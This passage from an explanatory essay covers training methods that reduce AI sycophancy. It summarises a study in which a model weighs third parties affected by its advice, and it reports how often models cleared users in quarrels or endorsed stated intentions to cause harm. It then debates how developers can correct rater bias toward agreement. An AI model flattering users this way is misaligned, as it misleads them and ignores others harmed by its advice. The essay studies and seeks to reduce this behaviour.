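*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judgement to consider people whom the user's rating leaves out. In a quarrel like the tenant's, a model lists others whom the advice would affect, such as the flatmate, and keeps the most relevant ones. It then writes several answers and judges whether the user and each of these people could accept the position each answer takes. Answers that everyone could accept count as better than answers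 that anyone would veto, and the model trains on these comparisons without any human rating the answers.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | Gap from how often people endorse the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | Share endorsed | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Quarrels in which Reddit readers blamed the user | Share in which the model cleared the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
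| The same quarrel told by each side | Share in which the model cleared both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The ideal is zero in every row. A model that criticised everyone would do well in the last three rows but badly in the first, because it would endorse users less often than people do.

The method asks whether everyone affected could accept the advice, rather than whether the user likes it. This is a more plausible standard for advice about quarrels, but it gives an unreasonable person a veto. If the tenant had been in the right and the simulated flatmate would not admit it, there might be no honest answer that both would accept.

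### Whether a filter needs its own measure of merit

These remedies invite a general objection:

1. To filter out approval given for the wrong reasons, a developer must know how far the ratings depart from merit.
2. To know that, it needs a measure of merit that does not depend on the ratings.
3. If it had such a measure, it could train on that and would not need the ratings.
4. So filtering ratings is either impossible or pointless.

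Step 3 leaves out the cost of trustworthy verdicts, which a developer may be able to afford for a few hundred comparisons but not for a hundred thousand. Suppose independent experts make 400 judgements of comparisons like the tenant's and pick the agreeing answer 40% of the time, while a large number of ordinary raters pick it 65% of the time. The difference in log-odds is about 1.0, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and the developer can subtract it from the log-odds of agreeing answers throughout the larger dataset. The developer still needs the ordinary ratings to learn everything else about the answers, such as which corrections are clear and kind.

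The proposal to test users with two models works the same way, since a few tens of expert judgements supply the single value needed to assess any number of users. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train without human labels, but chose their prompts and settings by checking them against a separate set of human answers.

Step 2 is also too strong. A developer can know that a consideration is irrelevant without knowing which answer is better. Anyone can see, without reading the lease, that five dollars does not improve a summary of it. A developer can measure a bonus's effect by comparing raters who receive it with raters on flat pay, without judging the answers. Wang and colleagues likewise needed to know only that a stock phrase should not count.

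This reply fails in several situations, such as when the trusted judges share the bias. If the experts also had a bias of 0.4 toward agreement, they would see the tenant's two answers as equally good. The developer would then estimate the raters' bias at 0.6 instead of 1.0, and its corrected model would still take the tenant's side half the time. This would be especially likely if the developer chose the experts because they agreed with earlier ratings.

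The trusted sample may also underestimate the bias, because experts can most easily check facts, while raters may favour agreement most strongly in private quarrels that nobody can check. If the bias were 0.3 on factual questions and 1.0 on quarrels, subtracting 0.3 everywhere would still leave the agreeing answer ahead by 0.3 in the tenant's case, and at β = 2 the model would take her side 65% of the time.

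Correcting for one known feature leaves the unknown ones in place. Training may also produce a new way of pleasing people that was absent from the trusted sample, so a developer would have to keep sampling the model as it changed.

Finally, the feature may sometimes be part of what makes an answer good, such as agreement when the user is right or reassurance when the tenant is frightened. Applying the same correction to every case then removes some merit along with the bias. For a poem about a goldfish, there may be no expert whose taste counts for more than the raters' own. The developer could still measure and remove the effect of a bonus, because money has nothing to do with how good a poem is, but it could not treat the reader's pleasure the same way, because giving pleasure is part of what a poem is for.
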